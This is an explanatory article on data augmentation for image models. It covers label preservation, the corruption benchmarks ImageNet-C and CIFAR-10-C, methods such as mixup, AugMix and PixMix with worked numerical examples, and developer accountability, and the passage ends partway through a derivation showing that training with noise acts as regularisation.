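# Data augmentation for robust deep learning, and who must account for its effects

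## What is data augmentation, and what counts as robustness?

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on altered or generated versions of its original examples, either alongside the originals or in place of them. Developers mostly do it because they have too few examples or because they want robustness, meaning that the model keeps working when its inputs look different from the ones it learned on. Augmentation also raises a question of responsibility, because whoever alters the training data also alters what the model does, sometimes in ways nobody intended.

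Suppose a developer has a photograph of a dog on a beach, labelled "dog". They can mirror it left to right, crop a strip off one side, or darken it. Each version is a different grid of numbers, but it still shows a dog. If the developer instead has a film review that reads "The film was surprisingly good", labelled "positive", they can replace "film" with "movie", swap two neighbouring words ("The film surprisingly was good"), or delete "surprisingly". *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces the difference between the two cases to what the data consist of. An image is made of pixels with colours and positions, so image alterations change the colours or move the pixels. A sentence is made of words held together by syntax. A developer can make a pixel slightly darker but can't make a similarly small change to a word, which is one reason text is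 harder to alter safely.

A developer can also use a generative model to produce entirely new examples, called generated data. The augmentation policy is the full rule for altering data (which operations to apply, how strongly, how often and in what order).

The idea is old. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, trace it back at least to 1992, when Henry Baird built a program that computed degraded versions of a given image. The designers of LeNet, an early neural network for reading handwritten digits, added distorted copies to their training set, and the designers of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning the standard approach to image recognition in 2012, used random crops, mirror images and colour changes. (Statisticians use the same term for an unrelated technique that adds auxiliary variables to a calculation.)

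### The training loss

Training adjusts a model's internal parameters, written θ, so as to make a number called the loss small. Suppose there are $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its label $y_i$. The model's output for an input $x$ is $f_\theta(x)$, and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the output departs from the label. The ordinary training loss is the average penalty:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

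Augmentation replaces each penalty with an average over altered versions of the same example:

$$L_{\text{aug}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim q(\cdot\mid x_i)}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is an altered example drawn from the probability distribution $q(\cdot\mid x_i)$, which the augmentation policy determines. The distribution depends on the original example $x_i$, so altered versions of the dog photograph come only from that photograph. If the policy always returns the original unchanged, the second formula reduces to the first.

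Suppose the policy leaves the dog photograph unchanged half the time, mirrors it a quarter of the time and darkens it a quarter of the time, and that the model's penalties on the three versions are 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2. The ordinary loss for this example is 0.2. The augmented loss is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.5, and most of that comes from the dark version. Training on the augmented loss will therefore push the model to improve in poor light, a weakness the ordinary loss does not measure.

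### Whether the label survives

The augmented loss replaces the input $x_i$ with $\tilde{x}$ but keeps the label $y_i$. An alteration is called label-preserving if the original label is still correct afterwards, and data augmentation relies on alterations of this kind. Mirroring a picture of a dog is label-preserving, but rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9 that is still labelled 6, so the loss penalises the model for correctly answering 9.

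The same operation can be suitable for one task and harmful for another. Shorten and Khoshgoftaar (2019), in *A survey on Image Data Augmentation for Deep Learning*, define an operation's "safety" as its likelihood of preserving the label. Rotations and flips are generally safe for telling cats from dogs but unsafe for telling 6 from 9. They add that every image operation changes the label at some strength. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) gives the example of shifting an image so far that the object leaves the frame and the label no longer matches the image.

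Practitioners do choose image operations to suit the data. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) shortened an existing list of operations for a data set of photographed house numbers. It removed all rotations because a rotated 6 can look like a 9, and sideways shifts because an 8 pushed half out of the picture can look like a 3. It kept up-and-down shifts, and for photographs of ordinary objects it kept the rotations and sideways shifts too.

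Few text augmentations are guaranteed to preserve the label. Deleting a random word from "not good", for example, may turn a negative review into a positive one. Yet *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that random swaps and deletions improved models more than synonym replacement did, although synonym replacement is safer. The added variety can apparently help a model more than a modest number of wrong labels hurts it. "Label-preserving" is therefore better understood as a matter of probability, and developers need to know roughly how likely a method is to keep the label correct. When a method changes the label on purpose, as some methods that blend two images do, they need to know exactly how it changes.

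### Altered afresh, stored, or collected

There are two ways to put the augmented loss into practice. In the first, which Chen and colleagues set out as an algorithm, the computer picks a small random batch $B$ of examples at each training step, draws a new random alteration for each one, and adjusts the parameters using the altered versions only:

$$g=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i),\,y_i\big),\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\,g$$

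The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the gradient, the direction in which the penalty rises fastest; $g$ is its average over the batch, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The dog photograph may be mirrored in one pass through the data and darkened in the next, and each altered copy is discarded after its step. Chen and colleagues point out that, on average, each step moves down the gradient of the augmented loss.

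The second way is to make a fixed number $K$ of altered copies of each example beforehand, store them, and train on the enlarged set as if it were ordinary data:

$$L_K(\theta)=\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_{ij}),\,y_i\big)$$

This only approximates the augmented loss. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) note in *The geometry of invariant learning* that a finite sample explores only part of the distribution of alterations, so the choice of $K$ matters. Altering data on the fly saves memory but slows training, while storing altered copies uses more memory but makes training faster.

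Augmenting data on the fly and storing augmented data in advance involve different settings. *A Data-Centric Approach to 3D Semantic Segmentation of Railway Scenes* (2025) tested both by pasting extra people into three-dimensional scans of railway surroundings. For the on-the-fly version, the setting was the probability of altering a scan at each training step. For the stored version, it was the ratio of added scans to originals, where 1.0 doubles the data set and 0.5 enlarges it by half. The best settings were a probability of 0.8 and a ratio of only 0.1, and the on-the-fly model performed better. This is only one task, but it shows that "we added pasted people" doesn't fully describe what a developer did.

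Augmentation differs from collecting more data, whether the altered copies are stored beforehand or made during training. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, explain that collection gathers samples by observing or measuring something, whereas augmentation generally derives many samples from one that already exists. *Optimizing the nnU-Net model for brain tumor (Glioma) segmentation* (2025), for example, describes a training set of 60 cases that the researchers enlarged to 360 by storing five altered copies of each, with simulated changes of patient orientation, elastic deformations and added noise. The larger set still contains only 60 original cases. A second version of their pipeline relied only on alterations made during training.

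In 2019, Shorten and Khoshgoftaar imagined putting each of 50 dog photographs and 50 cat photographs through 100 colour filters. This would produce 5,000 images of dogs and 5,000 of cats, all in the poses and shapes of the original 100 animals. They expected a model to overfit this set (memorise its peculiarities) more than it would overfit the original, and argued that no augmentation technique could repair a data set with very poor diversity. Generated data partly complicates this conclusion, because a generator trained on other collections can supply dogs unlike the original 50. But the new information then comes from those other collections, and the developer needs evidence that the generated dogs resemble real ones.

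### Three tests of robustness

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, define robustness as the ability to hold up under such shifts, including corrupted data, attacks and changes of domain. Robustness is usually compared with clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered test data from the same source as the training data.

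A corruption is an accidental degradation of the input, such as noise, blur, fog or compression. The tester applies a set $C$ of corruptions to the test images and takes the average accuracy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\big]$$

An adversarial example, by contrast, is an input that someone has altered deliberately, usually by a small amount, to make the model err. An average is no use here, because the attacker chooses. The tester asks how often the model stays right under every alteration δ up to some size $b$:

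$$P\big(f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for all }\ \lVert\delta\rVert\le b\big)$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, stress this contrast between the average case and the worst case, partly because many researchers had come to use "robustness" to mean only resistance to attack. Whether augmentation can provide that resistance is a separate question. The main candidate is adversarial training, which means training the model on attacks made against it as it learns.

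In a natural distribution shift, the test data come from a different setting than the training data, such as another hospital, another make of camera or a later year, and nobody has edited the inputs. Ashmore and colleagues mention a data set of German road signs for a system meant to drive on British roads. To test for such a shift, the tester needs a second collection of real, labelled data from the new setting, which is often the expensive part of the test.

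A vehicle's camera can encounter all three. A fly on the lens or a crack in it corrupts the image, a sticker designed to fool the model is an attack, and driving across a border causes a natural shift. A developer who reports better robustness after testing for only one of these has not yet shown anything about the other two.

### Scoring corruption: ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

For the corruption test there is a standard instrument. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Hendrycks and Dietterich took its validation images and applied 15 types of corruption by algorithm, each at five levels of severity, to make ImageNet-C. The types fall into four groups:

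- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images (32 pixels square) in ten classes.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich scale each one by the errors of a fixed baseline, AlexNet. If $E^{f}_{s,c}$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error and its mean are

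$$CE^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad mCE^{f}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}CE^{f}_{c}$$

Here is the calculation with invented error rates, in per cent, for two corruptions instead of 15.

| Corruption | Model, severities 1 to 5 | Sum | AlexNet, severities 1 to 5 | Sum | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 30, 35, 40, 50, 55 | 210 | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 350 | 210/350 = 0.60 |
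| Fog | 18, 25, 32, 38, 47 | 160 | 32, 36, 40, 44, 48 | 200 | 160/200 = 0.80 |

The mean corruption error is (0.60 + 0.80)/2 = 0.70, which papers usually print as 70. Lower is better. A score of 70 means that the model's errors come to about 70% of AlexNet's, averaged over corruptions. This is easy to confuse with the model's own error rate on the corrupted images, which is 37% (42% under noise, 32% under fog). Fog looks like the model's weaker point in the last column, although the model makes fewer mistakes under fog than under noise. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) avoids the confusion by reporting the plain average beside the scaled one, and notes that research groups have prepared the ImageNet-C test in slightly different ways.

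A model can score well simply because it is more accurate on clean and corrupted images alike, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error from its corrupted errors before dividing. If the invented model has a clean error of 10% and AlexNet has one of 30%, the relative score is (210 − 50)/(350 − 150) = 0.80 for noise and (160 − 50)/(200 − 150) = 2.20 for fog, a mean of 1.50. The model is therefore 50% worse than AlexNet on the relative measure, although it is 30% better on the original one.

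AlexNet and its successor ResNet-50, both real networks, showed a similar pattern. ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes on corrupted images but lost slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet did. Its clean error was 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%, and its mean corruption error was 76.7, but its relative score was 105.0. These figures date from 2019, and some larger networks of the time already did better on both measures.

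Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the benchmark's 15 test corruptions, because a model trained on them will look more robust than it is. They allow ordinary crops and mirror images, and they provide four extra corruptions for tuning. But blur and noise are natural choices for augmenting training images, so a developer's augmentation policy can overlap with the test unintentionally. Readers need to know what the policy included to interpret a good score.

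### What accountability means

Accountability for augmentation means that developers can say what they changed in the data, show what the change did to the model, and answer for those effects. In the engineering literature, Ashmore and colleagues call part of this assurance, which means producing evidence that a machine-learning component is safe enough for its intended use. The methods they list for augmentation, as for data collection, include documented processes and configuration management, which means keeping track of versions and guarding against unauthorised changes. Such evidence helps developers explain their changes and show the effects. To answer for those effects, a person or organisation has to correct the system, withdraw it or make good the harm, and the law partly determines who must do so.

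To report what changed in the brain-scan data set, the developer would have to state that 300 of the 360 entries are altered copies, and name the operations and their strengths. To show the effect, the developer would have to train at least one more model on the 60 originals alone, then compare the two models on patients whose scans were not used to train either. When developers alter the scans afresh at each training step, there is no enlarged data set to hand over. Nobody can then reconstruct which versions of a scan the model learned from unless the developer has kept the code, its settings and the seed of the random-number generator.

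## How do the main augmentation methods work?

Some methods have one setting and others have dozens, so how much a developer would have to record varies. Almost all are added to the crops and mirror images that image researchers have used since AlexNet, so the "baseline" in the comparisons below is usually a model trained on those rather than on unaltered photographs. Most of the results date from 2017 to 2021 and come from networks of that period, so they are more useful for comparing the methods than for judging how accurate a model can be today.

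### Noise and masking

The simplest alteration adds a small random number to every pixel. For Gaussian noise, the developer draws these numbers from a bell curve and chooses only its width. Speckle noise instead multiplies each pixel by one plus a random number, so it changes bright areas more than dark ones. For example, a draw of 0.1 raises a brightness of 200 to 220, but a brightness of 50 only to 55. Both methods need very little computation.

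Masking hides part of the image. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, set a square of pixels to zero at a random place in each training image and kept the original label. They were thinking of objects partly hidden behind other objects. Their first version hid the parts of the image to which the network responded most strongly, but a randomly placed square worked just as well, so they dropped the targeting.

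The main setting in Cutout is the side length of the square. DeVries and Taylor chose it by testing sizes on held-out images, settling on 16 pixels (half the image's width) for CIFAR-10 and 8 pixels for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Accuracy rose with the size of the square up to a point, then fell below that of a model trained without Cutout. They also let the square extend past the edge of the image, which proved critical. A 16-pixel square in the middle hides a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image, but one centred on a corner hides only a sixteenth. DeVries and Taylor suspect that the model needs to see some nearly complete images.

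Cutout reduced the error rate of the best network tested from 2.86% to 2.56% on CIFAR-10 and from 15.85% to 15.20% on CIFAR-100. The computer's main processor (CPU) can place the squares that Cutout masks in training images while the graphics processor (GPU) trains the network, so the method adds almost no training time.

### Mixing two examples

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, blended pairs of training images pixel by pixel and blended their labels in the same proportion. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are two images drawn at random and $y_i$ and $y_j$ are their labels, the new example is

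$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

Suppose $x_i$ is the photograph of the dog, $x_j$ is a photograph of a cat, and λ is 0.7. A pixel with brightness 200 in the first and 100 in the second becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. The labels, written as numbers with dog first and cat second, are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the mixed label is (0.7, 0.3).

Training with a mixed label discourages confident predictions on a blended picture. A classifier's usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. When the label is 70% dog and 30% cat, the penalty is 0.7 times the penalty for dog plus 0.3 times the penalty for cat. A prediction of 90% dog and 10% cat then has a penalty of 0.76, while a prediction of 70% dog and 30% cat has a penalty of 0.61.

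The computer draws a new mixing proportion λ each time from a Beta distribution, whose shape depends on a single setting, α. When α = 1, every proportion is equally likely, but with smaller values most draws fall near 0 or 1, so one of the two images dominates. Zhang and colleagues used α = 1 for the CIFAR collections. On ImageNet, they found that values from 0.1 to 0.4 helped and that large values caused underfitting.

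With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, mixup lowered the error rate from 23.6% to 22.1% after 200 passes through the data, but by only 0.2 percentage points after 90 passes. In a test on spoken commands, mixup helped a larger network but raised the error rate of the small network LeNet from 10.3% to 10.8% or 11.3%, depending on α.

Blended photographs look like double exposures. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, argued that this confuses a network about where the object is, and that Cutout wastes the pixels it hides. Their method cuts a rectangle out of one image and fills the hole with the same rectangle from another, and it divides the label according to area:

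$$\tilde{x}=M\odot x_A+(1-M)\odot x_B,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_A+(1-\lambda)y_B$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the first image stays and 0 inside the rectangle, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The rectangle's sides are $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times those of the image. With λ = 0.6 and an image 224 pixels square, the patch is about 142 pixels square and covers 40% of the area, so a dog image with a patch from a cat image gets the label (0.6, 0.4). The label depends only on the patch's area, so it is still 40% cat even if the patch contains only carpet.

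Yun and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for 300 epochs and measured an error rate of 21.40% with CutMix, compared with 23.68% for the baseline, 22.93% for Cutout and 22.58% for mixup. They reported each model's best result at any point in training, which somewhat understates all four error rates.

### Policies found by search or drawn at random

Each of these methods uses one operation that a person chose. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) instead has a computer search for a whole augmentation policy. Its 16 operations include rotating, shearing (slanting the image), shifting, inverting colours and changing contrast, and each has a probability and a strength. Two operations in a fixed order make a sub-policy, and the computer picks one sub-policy at random for every training image.

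One sub-policy that the search found for photographed house numbers shears the image with probability 0.9 and then inverts its colours with probability 0.8. An image that gets this sub-policy undergoes both changes 72% of the time, only the shear 18%, only the inversion 8% and neither 2%.

Each sub-policy has two operations, chosen from 16, and each operation has one of 10 strengths and one of 11 probabilities. A set of five sub-policies can therefore take about $(16\times10\times11)^{10}\approx 2.9\times10^{32}$ forms. That is too many to try, so Cubuk and colleagues searched with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a numerical reward. A controller network proposes a policy, a small "child" network trains with it, and the child's accuracy on held-out images is the reward used to update the controller. After about 15,000 proposals, they combined the five best policies into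 one with 25 sub-policies.

The search took an estimated 5,000 GPU hours for CIFAR-10, even though the child networks trained on only 4,000 of its images. The ImageNet search took an estimated 15,000 GPU hours, or 625 days on a single GPU. The resulting policies cut the best published error rate on CIFAR-10 from 2.1% to 1.5% and raised the best accuracy on ImageNet from 83.1% to 83.5%. The CIFAR-10 policies mostly changed colours, while those for house numbers made more use of geometric changes such as shears. *Population Based Augmentation* (2019) describes a related search that learns a schedule for changing the policy during training.

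Much of this searching proved unnecessary for accuracy. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) picks at random from 14 operations, one of which leaves the image unchanged, and applies each chosen operation at the same strength. The only two settings are $N$, the number of operations per image, and $M$, their strength. With $N$ = 2 there are 14² = 196 possible sequences, all equally likely. A developer can try a handful of values for $N$ and $M$ on the actual task and keep the best pair.

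With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, RandAugment and AutoAugment both reached 77.6% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for the baseline. With the larger EfficientNet-B7, RandAugment reached 85.0%, compared with 84.4% for AutoAugment and 84.0% for the baseline. In object detection, testing six RandAugment settings was enough to come within 0.3 points of a policy that had taken about 15,000 GPU hours to find.

Cubuk and colleagues also found a likely reason why the compute-intensive search had not done better. The best strength grows with the size of the network and, more surprisingly, with the size of the training set. AutoAugment searches with a small network on a small sample, so it can choose alterations that are too weak for the full network and dataset. On CIFAR-100, for example, the best setting was one operation at strength 2 for a narrow network and two operations at strength 14 for a wider version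 of it.

Both searches reward accuracy on unaltered held-out images. Any robustness is a by-product, and *RandAugment* left its effect on robustness as an open question.

### Repainting images with neural networks

A style-transfer network can make a photograph look like an oil painting, which fixed operations such as rotation and recolouring can't do. It keeps the layout of one image and applies the colours and brushwork of another. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) used one to repaint every ImageNet photograph once, in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. Each photograph keeps its label because repainting usually preserves the object's outline, though it replaces textures such as fur or metal.

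Geirhos and colleagues wanted to reduce networks' reliance on surface texture. They showed people and networks images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and an ordinary ResNet-50 chose it 22% of the time. Training on images repainted with different textures raised ResNet-50's share to 81%. Networks trained this way also withstood most of the distortions tested, with blur as the exception.

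However, repainted images are poor substitutes for photographs. ResNet-50 trained on them alone reached 60.2% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for normal training. Training on both gave 74.6%, and a final round of training on photographs alone raised this to 76.7%. Whether altered images are added to the originals or replace them can therefore matter more than how the images were altered.

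DeepAugment makes less predictable changes. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) passed photographs through two existing networks that output images, one built to sharpen pictures and one to compress them, while randomly damaging the networks. The damage might set some of a network's weights to zero, reverse their signs, or scramble the signals between layers. The output still shows the object, but with odd smears, colours and textures. Hendrycks and colleagues stored one distorted copy of the training set from each network and trained on both copies and the originals.

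The main test of DeepAugment was ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ResNet-50's error rate fell from 63.9% to 57.8% with DeepAugment and to 53.2% with both DeepAugment and AugMix. Speckle noise alone lowered it only to 62.1%. The gains did not extend to every natural shift. For example, photographs of shopfronts in another country were as hard to classify as before.

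A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps, allows more directed edits. The developer adds noise to the dog photograph until its details are gone, then has the model remove the noise under a written instruction such as "a dog in snow". The resulting image counts as generated data. The main settings are the instruction and the amount of noise. More noise allows a bigger change of scene, but it also makes the model more likely to change the dog's breed while the image keeps its old label.

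### AugMix, step by step

Applying many operations in a row gives variety, but it soon ruins the image. AugMix gets variety from several short chains of operations and averages their results, which keeps the picture recognisable. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, set it out as follows:

1. Draw three chains, each of one to three randomly chosen operations at random strengths.
2. Apply each chain $c_i$ separately to the original image $x$.
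3. Draw three random weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and average the three results with those weights.
4. Draw another random weight $m$ between 0 and 1, and blend the average with the original.

$$x_{\text{aug}}=\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,c_i(x),\qquad \tilde{x}=m\,x+(1-m)\,x_{\text{aug}}$$

In this example with invented numbers, one pixel on the dog's ear has a brightness of 200 on a scale from 0 to 255. Chain 1 rotates and shears the photograph, so a bit of sand with brightness 120 lands where the ear was. Chain 2 only posterises the photograph, which rounds brightness down to a few levels, so 200 becomes 192. Chain 3 shifts and rotates the photograph, which moves a patch of sky with brightness 195 to the same spot. It then solarises the photograph, which inverts bright pixels, so 195 becomes 255 − 195 = 60.

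With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.5 × 120 + 0.3 × 192 + 0.2 × 60 = 129.6. If $m$ is 0.4, the final brightness is 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 129.6, or about 158. The same weights apply to every pixel, so the result looks like the original photograph with faint tilted and recoloured copies of the dog laid over it.

AugMix also changes the loss. At each training step the computer makes two such versions of the image and runs all three through the model. The ordinary penalty applies only to the prediction for the original, $p_0$. A second term penalises disagreement between that prediction and the predictions for the altered versions, $p_1$ and $p_2$:

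$$\ell(p_0,y)+\gamma\,\text{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2)$$

$$\text{JS}=\frac{1}{3}\Big(\text{KL}[p_0\|\bar{p}]+\text{KL}[p_1\|\bar{p}]+\text{KL}[p_2\|\bar{p}]\Big)$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the average of the three predictions, and γ sets the weight of the second term, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when all three predictions agree. KL, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, is the sum over classes of $p\ln(p/\bar{p})$.

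Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the original, 0.8 for the first altered version and 0.4 for the second, with the rest going to "cat". The average prediction is 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for cat. The KL divergences of the three predictions from this average are 0.116, 0.026 and 0.192, and their mean, the disagreement term, is 0.111. The ordinary penalty for the original is −ln 0.9 = 0.105, so with γ = 1 the loss is about 0.217. If the model gave "dog" 0.7 for the second altered version, the disagreement term would fall to 0.022.

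The loss compares the label only with the model's prediction for the original image. If a colour change has made one bird look like another species, the model isn't trained directly to label the new picture as the old species. It is still trained to give similar predictions for both pictures, however, so the developer needs operations that preserve the label. Hendrycks and colleagues took their operations from AutoAugment's list and removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, which overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

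On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50's mean corruption error fell from 80.6 to 68.4, and its clean error fell from 23.9% to 22.4%. Adding repainted images lowered the mean corruption error further, to 64.9, but raised clean error to 25.2%. On CIFAR-10-C, the average error across four kinds of network fell from 29.0% to 12.5%.

Hendrycks and colleagues then tested the method's components separately, using one network on CIFAR-10-C. The baseline error rate was 26.9%. Single random chains reduced it to 17.0%, so random variety alone accounts for most of the gain. Mixing the chains without the disagreement term gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%. More mixing did not always help, since adding mixup raised the error rate to 13.3%.

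### How PixMix differs

AugMix mixes an image only with altered copies of itself. PixMix (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) also mixes in pictures unrelated to the task. These include 14,230 fractals (patterns that repeat at smaller and smaller scales) from an art website and 4,700 feature visualisations (images made to excite particular parts of a neural network). Hendrycks and colleagues chose them for their intricate structure, which random noise lacks.

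The procedure starts with the training image, which it alters with one ordinary operation half the time. It then runs a random number of mixing rounds, from zero to four. In each round, the computer picks either a freshly altered copy of the image or a picture from the collection, and adds it to the current result or multiplies the two, using random weights. Fractals belong to no class, so the label stays "dog", unlike in mixup. The method has no disagreement term and trains on one version of each image per step instead of three.

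Much of the benefit comes from the unrelated pictures. When Hendrycks and colleagues mixed images only with altered copies of themselves, results were much worse on every measure. On CIFAR-100-C, mixing in 300,000 ordinary photographs from the internet gave an error rate of 34.5%, compared with 30.5% for the fractals and feature visualisations.

### Cost, and what the developer must know beforehand

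*PixMix* also includes a comparison of most of these methods on ImageNet, all with ResNet-50. Lower is better in both columns of figures.

| Method | Clean error (%) | Mean corruption error | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and mirror images | 23.9 | 78.2 | None |
| Cutout | 22.6 | 76.9 | Almost none |
| mixup | 22.7 | 72.7 | Almost none |
| CutMix | 22.9 | 77.8 | Almost none |
| AutoAugment | 22.4 | 73.8 | About 15,000 GPU hours for the original search |
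| AugMix without its disagreement term | 22.8 | 71.0 | Up to nine operations per image |
| Style transfer | 25.4 | 70.9 | One pass through a style network per image |
| PixMix | 22.6 | 65.8 | About two mixing rounds per image; 18,930 stored pictures |

Cutout and CutMix improve clean accuracy but barely change the corruption score. In the *AugMix* tests on CIFAR-10-C, both methods did slightly worse than the baseline. Yun and colleagues reported that CutMix makes models more robust to corrupted inputs, but the table gives little support for that. A developer who picks a method by clean accuracy could easily pick one that doesn't improve robustness.

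PixMix's lead warrants some caution because its inventors ran the comparison and tested AugMix without the disagreement term. They left the term out because it needs at least three times the memory. That is a fair concern, but the table therefore understates what AugMix can do for a developer who has the memory.

Most users can download a finished AutoAugment policy instead of running the search themselves, which greatly reduces the computation they need. Cubuk and colleagues found that their ImageNet policy also helped with data sets of flowers, pets, cars and aircraft. DeepAugment, which is not in the table, requires two passes through image networks for every photograph and storage for two extra copies of the data set, but the developer only has to create those copies once.

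The methods also differ in how much they assume about the change to come. Noise suits a developer who expects a grainy sensor, and Cutout one who expects objects to be partly hidden. A diffusion edit requires the most foresight, because someone has to write down "snow" before the model can learn about snow. The searches behind AutoAugment and RandAugment don't require a forecast, but they do need held-out labelled images, and they tune the policy to images like those. AugMix, PixMix and DeepAugment are meant for changes that nobody has predicted. (How far training on one set of alterations helps with others is a separate question.)

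All of these methods require the developer to know something about the task. Repainting assumes that shape determines the label, which is reasonable for dogs but would be a mistake for telling silk from cotton. mixup requires the least knowledge, and Zhang and colleagues applied it unchanged to images, sound and tabular data, but the developer still has to choose α.

### Use with current models

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares models trained with RandAugment, DeepAugment, PixMix, mixup and repainted images, mainly on how well they detect inputs from outside the training distribution. The mixup model was the most accurate of these, at 78.6%, but it was much worse at detection, with an average score of about 80 against 87 to 90 for RandAugment, DeepAugment and PixMix. *PixMix* had reported the same weakness in mixup in 2021. Another model in the 2026 comparison, trained with a generally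 improved recipe, reached 80.0% accuracy.

The models that researchers choose to compare are weak evidence of what developers use in products. The methods all act on the data or the loss, so a developer can apply them to any image classifier, old or new. But the size of the gain may not be the same on newer networks. Most of the figures above come from ResNet-50 or smaller networks, and Cubuk and colleagues showed that the best strength of augmentation changes with the size of the network and of the training set. Settings copied from a 2019 paper will therefore probably be wrong for a much larger model.

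## Why does training on altered data make a model more robust?

A correct explanation of why augmentation works would help developers choose which alterations to try on a new model and predict the results. Researchers have proposed three main explanations: noise makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its inputs, transformations such as mirroring average out chance features of the training sample, and altered copies close to each original lead training to parameters that tolerate small changes. All three have mathematical support, but none explains all the results in the previous section.

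### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

The effect of noise is easiest to derive for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Let $x$ be the list of inputs, $w$ the list of weights and $y$ the correct answer, so that the prediction is $w\cdot x$ and the loss is the squared error. Now add to each input its own independent random number with mean 0 and variance $s^2$, and call the list of these numbers ξ. The loss becomes

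$$\big(w\cdot(x+\xi)-y\big)^2=(w\cdot x-y)^2+2(w\cdot x-y)(w\cdot\xi)+(w\cdot\xi)^2$$

Averaging over the noise removes the middle term, because the noise has mean 0. In the last term, products of two different noise values also average to 0, so only the squares remain, and each weight $w_j$ contributes $s^2w_j^2$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(w\cdot(x+\xi)-y)^2\big]=(w\cdot x-y)^2+s^2\lVert w\rVert^2$$

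Here $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Training on noisy inputs is therefore the same, on average, as training on clean inputs with an added penalty for large weights. This penalty is a form of regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely.

Suppose a model has two inputs, both equal to 1, and the correct answer is 2. The weights (1, 1) and (3, −1) both predict exactly 2, so they have the same clean loss. If we randomly add or subtract 0.5 from each input, the noise has a variance of 0.25. The penalty is this variance times the squared length of the weights, which is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 for (1, 1) and 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 for (3, −1). Counting confirms the second figure, since the four equally likely noise patterns move the prediction by 1, 2, −2 and −1, and the average of the squares is 2.5. Training with noise will therefore favour (1, 1).

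The penalty makes the model more robust to noise, but it also makes it less accurate on clean inputs. Suppose the true relationship is $y=2x$ for a single input whose average square is 1, and the noise variance is again 0.25. The augmented loss is smallest at a weight of 2/1.25 = 1.6 instead of 2. With this smaller weight, the average squared error rises from 0 to 0.16 on clean inputs and falls from 1.00 to 0.80 on inputs with the same noise.

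Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the argument to neural networks, where slopes take the place of weights. A slope is the amount by which one output changes when one input changes slightly. Bishop's loss is half the squared error, so the penalty is halved too. For $n$ examples it is

$$\frac{s^2}{2n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\sum_{k}\sum_{j}\left(\frac{\partial f_k(x_q)}{\partial x_{q,j}}\right)^2$$

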